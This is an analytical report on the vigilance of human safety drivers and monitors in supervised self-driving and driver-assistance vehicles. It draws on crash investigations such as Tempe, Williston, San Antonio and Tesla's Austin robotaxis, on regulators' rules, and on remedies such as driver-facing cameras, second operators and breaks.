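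Most operator takeovers at Waymo, a robotaxi company, had no effect on safety. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, and in more than 99.9 percent of cases the car would not have touched anything. The paper defines disengagement more broadly than California does, so the share would be different for the reports that companies file there.

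Disengagement counts also leave out failures that nobody noticed and that happened to cause no harm. A monitor who stops paying attention will take over less often, which makes the car look more reliable. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider disengagement rates a misleading measure of safety, and warn that companies may try to improve the rate instead of the car.

California plans to replace these reports, and the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the proposed measures, which include crashes, hard braking, certain system failures and miles travelled. Hard braking is useful because a car can record it even if the monitor noticed nothing. But a car that fails to recognise a hazard may not brake, so this measure will not capture every miss either.

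### The credit engineers give to a person

Engineers in other industries have long had to decide how much to rely on a person's response. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action one time in ten. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may reduce this to one in 100, the best rate HSE expects.

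Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company can count an alarm and the operator who answers it as reducing a risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction must treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. Such systems, which include automatic shutdown devices, must meet a formal reliability standard.

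HSE also cites industry guidance that such an alarm should be independent of the system that controls the plant and stay visible while it is active. The operator should have a simple written procedure that is always the same. The company should state how much work it expects the operator to handle and how well, then check both.

An operator's response to an alarm does not automatically qualify for even a one-in-ten failure rate in a safety analysis. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether a particular alarm deserves this credit. (LOPA, or layer of protection analysis, is a method for estimating how much several safety layers reduce a risk.) The tool takes into account how soon the operator must respond and how long they need to decide and act. HSE (2016) noted that IEC 61511, the main standard for such systems, gives little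 or no guidance on including human factors in this analysis. The one-in-ten figure is therefore better understood as a cautious convention than as a measured rate of human failure.

All these figures are for someone who hears an alarm. A safety driver often gets no alarm and has seconds to respond, so a company should have strong evidence before assuming that the driver misses fewer than one failure in ten. If the driver missed one in ten, the second car in the example would have an accident every 100,000 miles, five times as often as in the example.

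The example assumes that the early prototype's monitor missed one failure in 10,000, which is 100 times better than the best figure HSE accepts. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because a plant operator may not hear a particular alarm for a year, while this monitor corrected the car every day and was almost driving it. But if the monitor was much worse than assumed, the early test was also more dangerous, and the later test could be an improvement despite the monitor's declining attention.

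Car engineers use a related idea called controllability, which is how easily people could avoid the harm from a hazard. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, they rate each hazard by its controllability, how severe the harm could be and how often the situation arises. More controllable hazards lead to less demanding requirements for the system.

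According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, class C2 means that at least 90 percent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. This is a different measure from HSE's one in ten, despite the similar figure. If 90 percent of drivers can correct a sudden pull on the steering wheel, that does not show how often one driver will do so after months of watching a car that steers itself. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) criticises ISO 26262 for not making clear how engineers should gather evidence for the rating they choose.

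ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* would not have settled the matter for Uber's prototype in any case, because it applies to systems in series production vehicles.

### The case for safety drivers

In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, written in 2018 after the Tempe crash, the technology writer Brad Templeton defends the use of safety drivers. He acknowledges that road testing puts the public at risk, but points out that society accepts the same from learner drivers. They practise on public roads beside an instructor, who may have a second brake pedal. Testing can have a wider benefit than a learner's practice, because lessons from one car can improve every car in the fleet.

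Templeton wants companies to measure the car and the safety driver together and compare them with an ordinary driver. He estimates that ordinary drivers have a police-reported accident about once every 500,000 miles, injure someone once every 2 million miles and kill a pedestrian once every 600 million. If a test does better than these rates, he argues, it is no worse for the public than pizza delivery, which people tolerate for a much smaller benefit.

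This target is sensible because it limits the accident rate in the formula and does not reward a company for improving the car while its monitors get worse. But a test can match ordinary drivers on one kind of accident and still injure people more often. In the example, the second car's accident rate of one per 500,000 miles equals Templeton's figure for accidents that reach the police. If each of those accidents injured someone, the test would cause injuries four times as often as ordinary driving.

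The comparison with learner drivers works best for self-driving cars that are early in development. A learner makes frequent mistakes of a familiar kind, so the instructor has good reason to watch. But lessons usually end once the learner becomes competent, while a safety driver's job continues through months when the car hardly ever goes wrong.

Templeton writes that better cars make constant attention harder, and that there may be a "valley of danger" in which a car is good enough to make people complacent but not good enough to go unsupervised. He suggests that no system is too poor to test with a safety driver, since people use cruise control safely, but that some systems may be too good. Koopman would disagree about the poorest systems. The comparison with cruise control also favours Templeton's argument, because the user still has to steer.

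Templeton expects the car's errors and the safety driver's to be reasonably independent, or even to offset each other, because people may concentrate harder in complicated traffic. But the Tempe crash shows how the errors can coincide. Elaine Herzberg was crossing where Uber's software was not designed to account for a pedestrian and where few drivers would have expected one.

Uber's cars also complicate Koopman's account. Templeton cites a report that they needed help from safety drivers about once every 13 miles, which would seem frequent enough to keep a person alert. But a fleet average is weak evidence about one operator on a route she had driven 73 times. Many of the interventions may also have been for minor problems. A monitor who often corrects clumsy driving can still come to believe that the car will always stop for a pedestrian, so the relevant rate is how often they see it fail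 to stop for one.

### What does the testing record show?

The death in Tempe looks bad for Uber given how few miles its cars had driven. Streetsblog USA's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren't Safer Than Human Drivers, They Shouldn't Be on* (2018) reports that Uber had passed 2 million self-driving miles in September 2017 and was adding a million every 100 days. At that pace, it would have reached about 4 million by the crash. American drivers travelled about 86 million miles for every road death in 2016. At that rate, the chance of a death in 4 million miles is less than 5 percent.

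However, this calculation singles out Uber because it had the crash. Several companies were testing, and the more miles they drove in total, the more likely it was that one of them would have a death by chance. City streets also differ from the mix of roads covered by the national figure. One death is therefore some reason to think Uber's tests were more dangerous than ordinary driving, but it cannot show by how much.

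Evidence on less serious crashes is mixed. Insurance Journal's *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* describes a study that found a lower crash rate for Google's test cars than for ordinary vehicles, after the researchers adjusted for crash severity and the many crashes that ordinary drivers never report. But Robbie Miller, a former Uber executive, claimed in Streetsblog SF's *Brake Time Automatic Vehicle Testing Endangers Pedestrians* (2019) that the industry's test cars crashed more often than a normal driver would in the same places.

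Both could be right, since Google was only one company and had unusually long experience. Gaps in the public data make Miller's claim hard to check. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not how many miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot calculate a company's crash rate.

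Waymo has published more detail than most companies. Schwall and colleagues, all Waymo employees, studied 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019. The cars had 19 contacts with other vehicles or people, including very minor ones. In another 27 cases, the operator took over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have had a contact. So the operators prevented about 59 percent of the 46 contacts that would have occurred without them.

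The operators did somewhat better in serious cases. Seven events on these supervised drives would have set off an airbag in at least one vehicle if the operators had done nothing, and they prevented or softened five of them. In the other two, one driver hit the Waymo from behind while going 23 mph over the speed limit, and another ran a red light.

The figures depend on Waymo's own simulation, which predicted a single response from each of the other road users, although real people vary. They also don't give the miss probability, because many of the 19 contacts were not failures an operator could have caught. In 13 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. If the operators could have prevented none of the 19, they caught all 27 failures they had a chance to catch. By the same calculation as before, we can then say with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate was below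 10.5 percent. Even on this favourable reading, 6.1 million miles are too few to establish that Waymo's operators were much more reliable than HSE's typical plant operator with an alarm.

In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, Templeton argues more broadly for accepting some risk, because automated cars could prevent many deaths and delays could let more people die. That may justify testing at a risk slightly above that of ordinary driving, but not risks that a company could remove cheaply, as Uber could have done by reviewing its camera recordings.

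## What happened when drivers and robotaxi attendants became the monitors?

Uber chose and trained its safety drivers and could dismiss them. A carmaker that sells driver assistance gives much the same monitoring job to anyone who buys the car, and nobody limits how long these customers drive or checks whether they have been drinking.

Some customers also help develop the product. A beta is an unfinished version of software that a company releases partly so that users will expose its faults. When a beta of driver assistance makes a mistake, the owner has to correct it, and the carmaker can use the mistake to improve the software. These customers do the same work that Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to do, even though they are paying the carmaker.

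Tesla has renamed its most advanced driver-assistance system from Full Self-Driving to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Regulators and car experts had called the old name misleading because drivers must watch the road at all times, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). The new name describes the driver's task more accurately but does not change it.

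That task can leave a driver with very little to do. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review from Tufts University, cites an analysis of one advanced system that, on real roads, needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. Such a car is probably in Koopman's "valley of degraded supervision".

### Williston and Culver City

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The day was clear and the road was dry. The car gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver took no action to avoid the crash. NHTSA found that his last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the crash that killed him.

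Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes before the crash. In that time, Automotive Fleet reports, the car detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds and displayed seven requests to put them back. But a steering-wheel sensor detects force, so it can miss a light touch and cannot detect where a driver is looking. The driver's failure to react to a truck across the road in daylight is therefore stronger evidence of inattention than the 25 seconds.

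Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a truck crossing its path, so only the driver could deal with that hazard. ITS Digest's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* adds that the NTSB considered the steering-wheel check an ineffective way to keep drivers engaged, and that Tesla later shortened the time drivers could take their hands off the wheel before the car warned them. The NTSB named both the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as part of the probable cause.

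On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in a carpool lane in Culver City, California. A fire engine stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights on. The vehicle in front moved right to go round it. With the lane apparently clear, the Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph, according to the NTSB. Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019) reports that the collision warning sounded 0.49 seconds before impact and the automatic brakes did not activate. Nobody was hurt.

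The driver was not texting or talking on his phone. FenderBender's *NTSB Report Indicates Autopilot Engaged in Crash* (2019) reports that his hands were off the wheel for all but 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds. The sequence is hard for a monitor to handle because driver assistance is best at following another car, so the driver has had no reason to intervene for many minutes. The hazard becomes visible only when the car in front moves away.

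The board blamed the driver's inattention, his overreliance on Autopilot, and his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reports that the board also blamed a system that let him disengage from driving. Two months later, in the Tempe case, the board listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. It is hard to see why a design that tolerates inattention should be part of the cause in one case but not in the other.

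After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to tell whether a driver was engaged. In March 2026, all six requests were still open, and the NTSB rated five of the companies' responses acceptable and one unacceptable.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA closed its Williston inquiry but reserved the right to act later. In 2020 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA evaluate Autopilot for safety defects and make sure Tesla corrected any it found. The recommendation followed a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver had been playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was on. In March 2026 it was still open, although the NTSB rated NHTSA's response as acceptable.

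NHTSA also investigated Autopilot more broadly, including how well it kept drivers engaged. Tesla recalled cars with the system in December 2023, and NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Even a good remedy leaves some crashes, so to measure the recall's effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile on Autopilot before and after it, on similar roads.

The agency's next large case concerns Full Self-Driving. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded an investigation, begun in 2024, into crashes in fog, sun glare and dust. The Associated Press reports that in the nine crashes under examination, the software did not quickly alert drivers that the cameras were failing to detect hazards. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine. The case could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. A separate investigation covers cars that ran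 red lights while using the system.

A crash with driver assistance switched on can result from the driver overriding the system rather than from a lapse in vigilance. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model 3 driver in Texas who pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, and hit a family's house, killing a 76-year-old woman. A count of crashes "on Autopilot" may include cases like this.

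### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. The NTSB investigated two fatal nighttime crashes from early 2024, each involving a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), contains unusually detailed evidence of what a customer was looking at just before a crash.

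In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford doing about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. In the five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central touchscreen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. He was probably using the navigation system. WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that he was looking for a charging station.

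None of his last three glances at the screen reached two seconds, the limit NHTSA recommends to companies designing such screens. The earlier calculation about glances assumed that anyone who looks at the road notices what is there, so he would have counted as almost perfect. He looked at the road three times and did not react. Four-tenths of a second is apparently too short to recognise a stopped car at night, at least for someone who expects the road to be clear.

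The camera did not help because it sounded an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. It alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Over the last 30 seconds, he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds.

In Philadelphia, on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both of their drivers. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone, but the camera recorded her as looking ahead for the last five seconds. Investigators later put their own driver in the same position, with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the camera recorded him as looking at the road.

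In both cases, a driver ahead had noticed the obstacle in time to swerve around it moments earlier. Neither Ford vehicle braked or steered. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars to the sensors and sudden braking is dangerous. Uber gave a similar reason for delaying braking. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect that generation of automatic emergency braking to respond in such conditions.

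BlueCruise still allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. At night between 65 and 80 mph, the driver was therefore almost the only safeguard against hitting a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit on the cruise control's response, so even a conscientious customer had no easy way to learn when watching mattered most.

Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with the board's criticism, because the system can work as Ford intended and still rely on attention that drivers do not give. The board asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, limit speeding and improve the camera. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

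From September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to have stronger automatic braking that can avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least begin to brake at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that a car traveling at 74 mph that began braking as early as one at 62 mph would hit at about 39 mph. The lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

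### What drivers do on real roads

Most experiments on driver assistance are too short to show how drivers change as they get used to it. *Underload on the Road* lists 20 papers on vigilance in partly automated cars, and only two of them, with 22 and ten drivers, tested people on real roads. No drive in the list lasted more than an hour. The review also left out studies in which people could do something else while driving, so it cannot show how often owners pick up a phone.

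The NTSB cites other studies, conducted on real roads, in which drivers handled devices more when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually, and their average and longest glances away from the road were longer. These findings are clearer than the mixed ones Vasta and Biondi described. The difference could arise because drivers become less cautious as they gain experience with a system, which would make a study's result depend on how long its drivers had used one.

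These drivers could also choose when to look away. If they did so mainly on empty roads, their longer glances would be less dangerous than they appear. The crashes in Culver City and San Antonio show how that strategy can fail, since a driver following another car can judge the road safe just before that car moves aside and reveals an obstacle.

### Do supervised cars crash less?

Tesla has long argued that its customers are safer with the system on. It told Fortune (2019) that, based on billions of miles, drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter highly critical of the company, reports that by 2026 Tesla was claiming about nine times fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving than human drivers have.

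Crash rates with and without driver assistance are hard to compare, mainly because people use it on easier roads. Suppose that every car, with or without the system, crashes once per 5 million miles on highways and once per million in cities. If 95 percent of the miles driven with the system are on highways, it will have one crash per 4.2 million miles. Ordinary driving, with 30 percent of its miles on highways, will have one per 1.3 million. The system will appear more than three times as safe even though it has no effect on crash rates on either kind of road.

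Tesla now publishes the split between highway and other miles, and Motorhead reports that the share off the highway rose from 36 to 42 percent in the year to October 2026. At 42 percent, the false advantage in the example shrinks to about 1.4 times, so road type alone would not explain a ninefold difference on these invented numbers. The cars and drivers also differ. Teslas are newer than the average car, and drivers can switch the system off when conditions get difficult, so the riskiest miles are counted as driven without it.

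Airbag crashes are rarer than police-reported ones, so a comparison is fair only if both sides count the same kind. Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, 414 of them off the highway, and reports that crashes grew faster than miles. Part of that growth could come from the shift towards city streets, even if neither the software nor drivers' attention got worse.

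A better comparison uses similar cars with and without the system. IIHS, the American insurers' research institute, compared Nissan and BMW models this way, accounting for differences such as headlights. The NTSB reports that IIHS found no lower crash rate for cars with Level 2 systems than for cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The models dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The result also isn't evidence that the systems cause crashes.

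Companies that tell regulators the driver must always watch have not always told customers the same. WDBO reports that at the BlueCruise hearing, Jennifer Homendy, who now chairs the NTSB, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. Homendy concluded at the hearing that systems like BlueCruise are mainly a convenience.

Public crash reports cannot settle the dispute. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes with Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Much of that gap is probably due to how companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars report many of them automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum. In 2017 the NTSB asked for companies to report the miles driven with these systems on, and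 in 2026 it closed that request as unmet.

Even if a sound comparison showed that supervised Teslas crash less often than other cars, it would not show how safely the software would drive alone, because the crash record also reflects the drivers' corrections.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee it called a safety monitor in each car. Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the monitor sits in the front passenger seat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes crashes with the monitor behind the wheel. A monitor in the passenger seat cannot reach the pedals, and so has less power to correct a mistake they have noticed.

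From July to November 2025, Tesla reported nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles, or one per 55,000. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after an allowance for unreported crashes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tesla, since robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that an ordinary driver might never mention. Waymo's supervised cars around Phoenix are a closer match, with one contact per 321,000 miles. That is about a sixth of Tesla's rate, a large gap even though the cities, years and reporting rules differ.

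Nine crashes are also too few to give a precise rate. Chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash per 29,000 miles to one per 122,000, and the mileage is itself approximate.

Until May 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of these crashes as confidential. In two of the newly released accounts, a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the operator took over, sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, an operator took control of a stopped car and drove it into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor on board and no passengers.

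According to Engadget, remote staff at other robotaxi companies usually advise the software and do not drive. The out-of-the-loop problem is probably severe for someone who takes over from a distance and sees only what the cameras show. The monitor in the car did not prevent either collision, and the published accounts do not establish why. The monitor may have assumed that the operator could see the fence, or may have had no time or means to stop the car.

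Other reports describe clipped mirrors and a dog that ran into the road. By mid-May 2026 the Austin total had reached 17, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*. The title refers to an April crash in which a pickup truck rolled into a stationary robotaxi, and even a perfect monitor could have done little about it.

Tesla had meanwhile begun to run some Model Y cars in Texas with no monitor. On 3 September 2026 it started commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards. In October it began to assess a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones.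 Loynds (2026) counts eight Cybercab crashes in about two months in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

### Did the attendants make a difference?

The nine crashes of 2025 are those the monitors did not prevent. Nobody outside Tesla can tell how many they did prevent, because the crash reports are consistent with a wide range of prevention rates. If the monitors stopped none, the cars would have had nine crashes without them. If they stopped 59 percent of potential contacts, as Waymo estimates its operators did, there would have been about 22 crashes, and if they stopped 90 percent, 90.

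Comparing crashes before and after Tesla removed the monitors does not isolate the monitors' effect, because the software also changed, the service spread to new areas, and the Cybercab is a different vehicle. The Cybercab's eight crashes also lack a mileage figure, so its crash rate can't be calculated. If Tesla sent its first unmonitored cars to easier streets, they could have had fewer crashes per mile than the monitored cars even if the monitors had been useful.

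Tesla could come close to an answer with the Model Y, which it has run in Austin both with and without monitors. It would have to randomly assign monitored and unmonitored cars with the same software to the same streets, then publish the miles and crashes for each group. It could also publish every intervention with an estimate of what would have happened without it, as Waymo did for its Phoenix operators.

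## Can cameras, second operators and breaks keep a monitor attentive?

A company whose vehicles still need a monitor has to make that person as reliable as it can. It can check that the monitor is awake or facing the road, add another person, shorten the watch or change the task. Each remedy prevents some lapses but not others, and several require someone else to keep watch.

### Buttons, pedals and steering-wheel sensors

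The oldest of these devices come from the railways. In many cabs, a light or buzzer comes on every minute or so, and the train brakes unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. A simpler version is a pedal that the driver must hold down. Both can stop a train whose driver has collapsed, but they don't show whether the driver is looking at the signals. After thousands of presses, the response becomes a habit that a drowsy driver can carry out without thinking about the track.

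Sharpe and Tyndall's *Designing for human attention* attributes a 2013 derailment in New York that killed four people to a momentary lapse of sustained attention. The train entered a 30 mph curve at 82 mph. But the NTSB concluded that the driver had fallen asleep because of undiagnosed sleep apnoea, so the case is weak evidence about the attention of people who are awake. It is better evidence about the pedal in his cab, which was meant to stop the train if he released it. The pedal did not stop the train, presumably because his foot stayed on it.

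Carmakers built a similar check into driver assistance. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared seven Level 2 systems on sale around 2017. Most used the steering to judge whether the driver was engaged, and only Cadillac's used a driver-facing camera. Tesla's had the most warning stages. It first showed a message to hold the wheel, added beeps after 15 seconds, and after 30 seconds slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the drive. The hazard lights came on after 37 seconds, in which time a car at a steady 60 mph covers about a kilometre.

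IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how people adapt to such warnings. Fourteen people who had never used driver assistance drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car monitored the driver with a sensor that measures turning force on the wheel, and it issued 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

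The drivers usually responded to reminders within three seconds. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to stop the warnings from escalating, but in the ten seconds before and after each reminder, they increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. A company that counted only the escalations would wrongly conclude that its customers had become much more attentive.

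The trial was small, and one person caused 12 of the 16 cases in which the car went through every warning and locked the driver out. It also had no group without reminders, so it cannot show whether the reminders made drivers more attentive.

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also lent 29 people a Volvo with driver assistance for four weeks each. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. Volvo improved the attention reminders partway through the project, yet drivers with the new version were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system. The researchers had changed how they recruited people, so this doesn't prove that the new reminders failed, but there is no sign that they solved the problem.

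### What a gaze camera can detect

A driver-facing camera comes closer to measuring attention than a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel. It estimates where the driver's head is pointing and, in better systems, where the eyes are pointing. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head away from the road, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward while reading a phone. Eye tracking can miss this too, as the NTSB found when it held a phone at the top of a Ford's steering wheel.

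How much a camera helps depends on how soon it sounds an alert. In the earlier example, a monitor looks away for a third of the time, ten seconds at a stretch, and has three seconds after each hazard appears to look up and prevent an accident. That monitor misses 23 percent of hazards. If a camera sounds an alert after five seconds of looking away and the monitor looks up one second later, the monitor still misses 17 percent, assuming the total time spent looking away stays the same. If the alert comes after two seconds, no glance away lasts longer than three seconds, and the monitor misses none.

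An alert with a two-second limit would also sound when a driver looks over their shoulder before changing lanes or searches for a street sign. People who hear many needless alerts tend to ignore them or switch them off, which gives a carmaker a reason to choose a longer limit. A short limit also achieves little if a brief glance at the road resets it, as it did in the Ford that crashed in San Antonio. Even when a driver's eyes are on the road, a camera cannot reliably detect whether they are daydreaming or looking at a hazard without taking it in.

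Other sensors might come closer to detecting such lapses. Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, asked 23 hospital workers to press a key whenever a red dot appeared, while a wristband and an eye tracker recorded their heart rate, skin temperature and eye movements. His models used these measurements, along with the room temperature and how well people had slept, to predict average reaction times with a typical error of 17 to 31 milliseconds. But the averages covered a minute or a whole session, and a safety driver's employer needs to know whether the driver has lapsed in the last two seconds, which is much harder to predict.

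An alert can at least bring a distracted person's attention back. In a driving simulator, Prendez had 36 people take part in a video meeting while the car drove itself towards roadworks. Some heard two beeps 15 seconds before the roadworks, and others heard continuous beeping starting six seconds before. Those with the later, more urgent warning responded significantly faster, but they also had less than half as long to respond, so the deadline may explain their speed as much as any gain in alertness. Both warnings were also triggered by the approaching roadworks. A driver-facing camera can trigger an alert when the car has detected nothing ahead, but the driver then has to find the hazard without help.

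### What Euro NCAP and the UN require

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, greatly increased the credit it gives for driver monitoring in 2026. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts used to earn two points, while more advanced monitoring can now earn 25. To get the highest rating, a car must track the driver's eyes and head continuously, so a sensor in the steering wheel is no longer enough. The car must also adjust its other safety systems to the driver's state. In what Euro NCAP calls high sensitivity mode, those systems warn or intervene earlier. A car can earn further credit if it stops safely when the driver becomes unresponsive.

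Linking driver-monitoring cameras to other safety systems probably improves safety more than a better alert would. If the camera detects that the driver is looking down, the car can prepare to brake sooner, which helps even if the driver never looks up. But this helps only with hazards the car can detect, so it would have done little for a pedestrian whose path the software had predicted wrongly.

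Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the manufacturer declares how long a driver can look away before the system registers a long distraction, and testers check the claim on video. They also drive the car on public roads, and Euro NCAP may withhold the points if drivers would find the system seriously unacceptable. This discourages carmakers from fitting a system so irritating that owners turn it off. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports high acceptance of a camera-based system, but owners can like a system that does little for their attention.

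A carmaker can sell a car with a poor Euro NCAP rating, but in countries that apply UN Regulation 171, driver assistance systems must meet its minimum requirements to be approved. The regulation leaves responsibility with the driver. It also covers how a system detects a disengaged driver and when it must ask the driver to put their hands on the wheel.

Changes to UN R171 under consideration in 2026 would give drivers less to do. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a proposal that would strengthen driver monitoring but also cover manoeuvres that the car starts by itself away from highways, and periods when it does not prompt drivers to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal to let cars operate without that prompt at up to 130 km/h on highway-like roads.

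The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted the broader proposal as a draft and sent it to the body that decides on vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that the other changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. This objection is serious because a driver with less to do will probably have more lapses, even though better monitoring should reduce them. If regulators treat a camera as a reason to allow more automation, the extra lapses could cancel out the camera's safety benefit.

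### A second operator

If two operators each miss 2 percent of dangerous failures, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same failure only 0.04 percent of the time, or once in 2,500 failures. Adding the second operator would then cut missed failures by a factor of 50, which few other remedies could match.

But misses are unlikely to be independent. Both operators do the same dull job in the same car at the same hour, and both have seen the car handle the route many times. Some hazards are also hard for anyone to see. Suppose that one failure in 100 involves a pedestrian whom neither operator could spot in time, and that each operator independently misses about 1 percent of the others. Each still misses about 2 percent overall, but both miss about 1 percent. Adding the second operator therefore halves the misses, whereas it would cut them by a factor of 50 if all misses were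 independent.

People may also watch less carefully because somebody else is watching. Suppose an operator working alone misses 2 percent of problems. If two operators' misses were otherwise independent, each would have to miss more than 14 percent before the pair did worse than the lone operator. So a second person can still help even if both become several times less careful.

Laboratory evidence is less encouraging than this calculation. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid had failed to flag and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Similarly, several officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked the ship's position against the same faulty receiver.

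A company can make two operators less likely to miss the same hazard by giving them different information. One could watch the road while the other watches a display of the objects the software has detected and their predicted paths. The second operator might then notice, while a pedestrian is still some distance away, that the software keeps changing how it classifies the person. But the second operator can become absorbed in the display, and has to understand it and warn the first within seconds.

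The second person can also watch the first. In an experiment that Prendez reviewed, Claypoole and colleagues had 284 people monitor two-digit numbers alone, with an observer in the room, or under electronic observation. Prendez lists an observer's presence among the measures that improved vigilance. A colleague looking at a phone is far easier to notice than a rare software fault, because phone use can go on for minutes and looks the same every time. Uber lost this check when it moved to one operator, and later restored it.

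### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth restored performance with a half-hour break, and much shorter breaks can also work. Two of the 52 studies that Prendez reviewed tested breaks. Finkbeiner and colleagues gave people 45-second video breaks during a short vigilance task. Ralph and colleagues interrupted Mackworth's clock test with either a rest or a demanding visual task, and both helped. The benefit of the demanding task suggests that people need a change at least as much as a rest, which fits the theories of monotony better than the theory that watching uses up a general mental resource.

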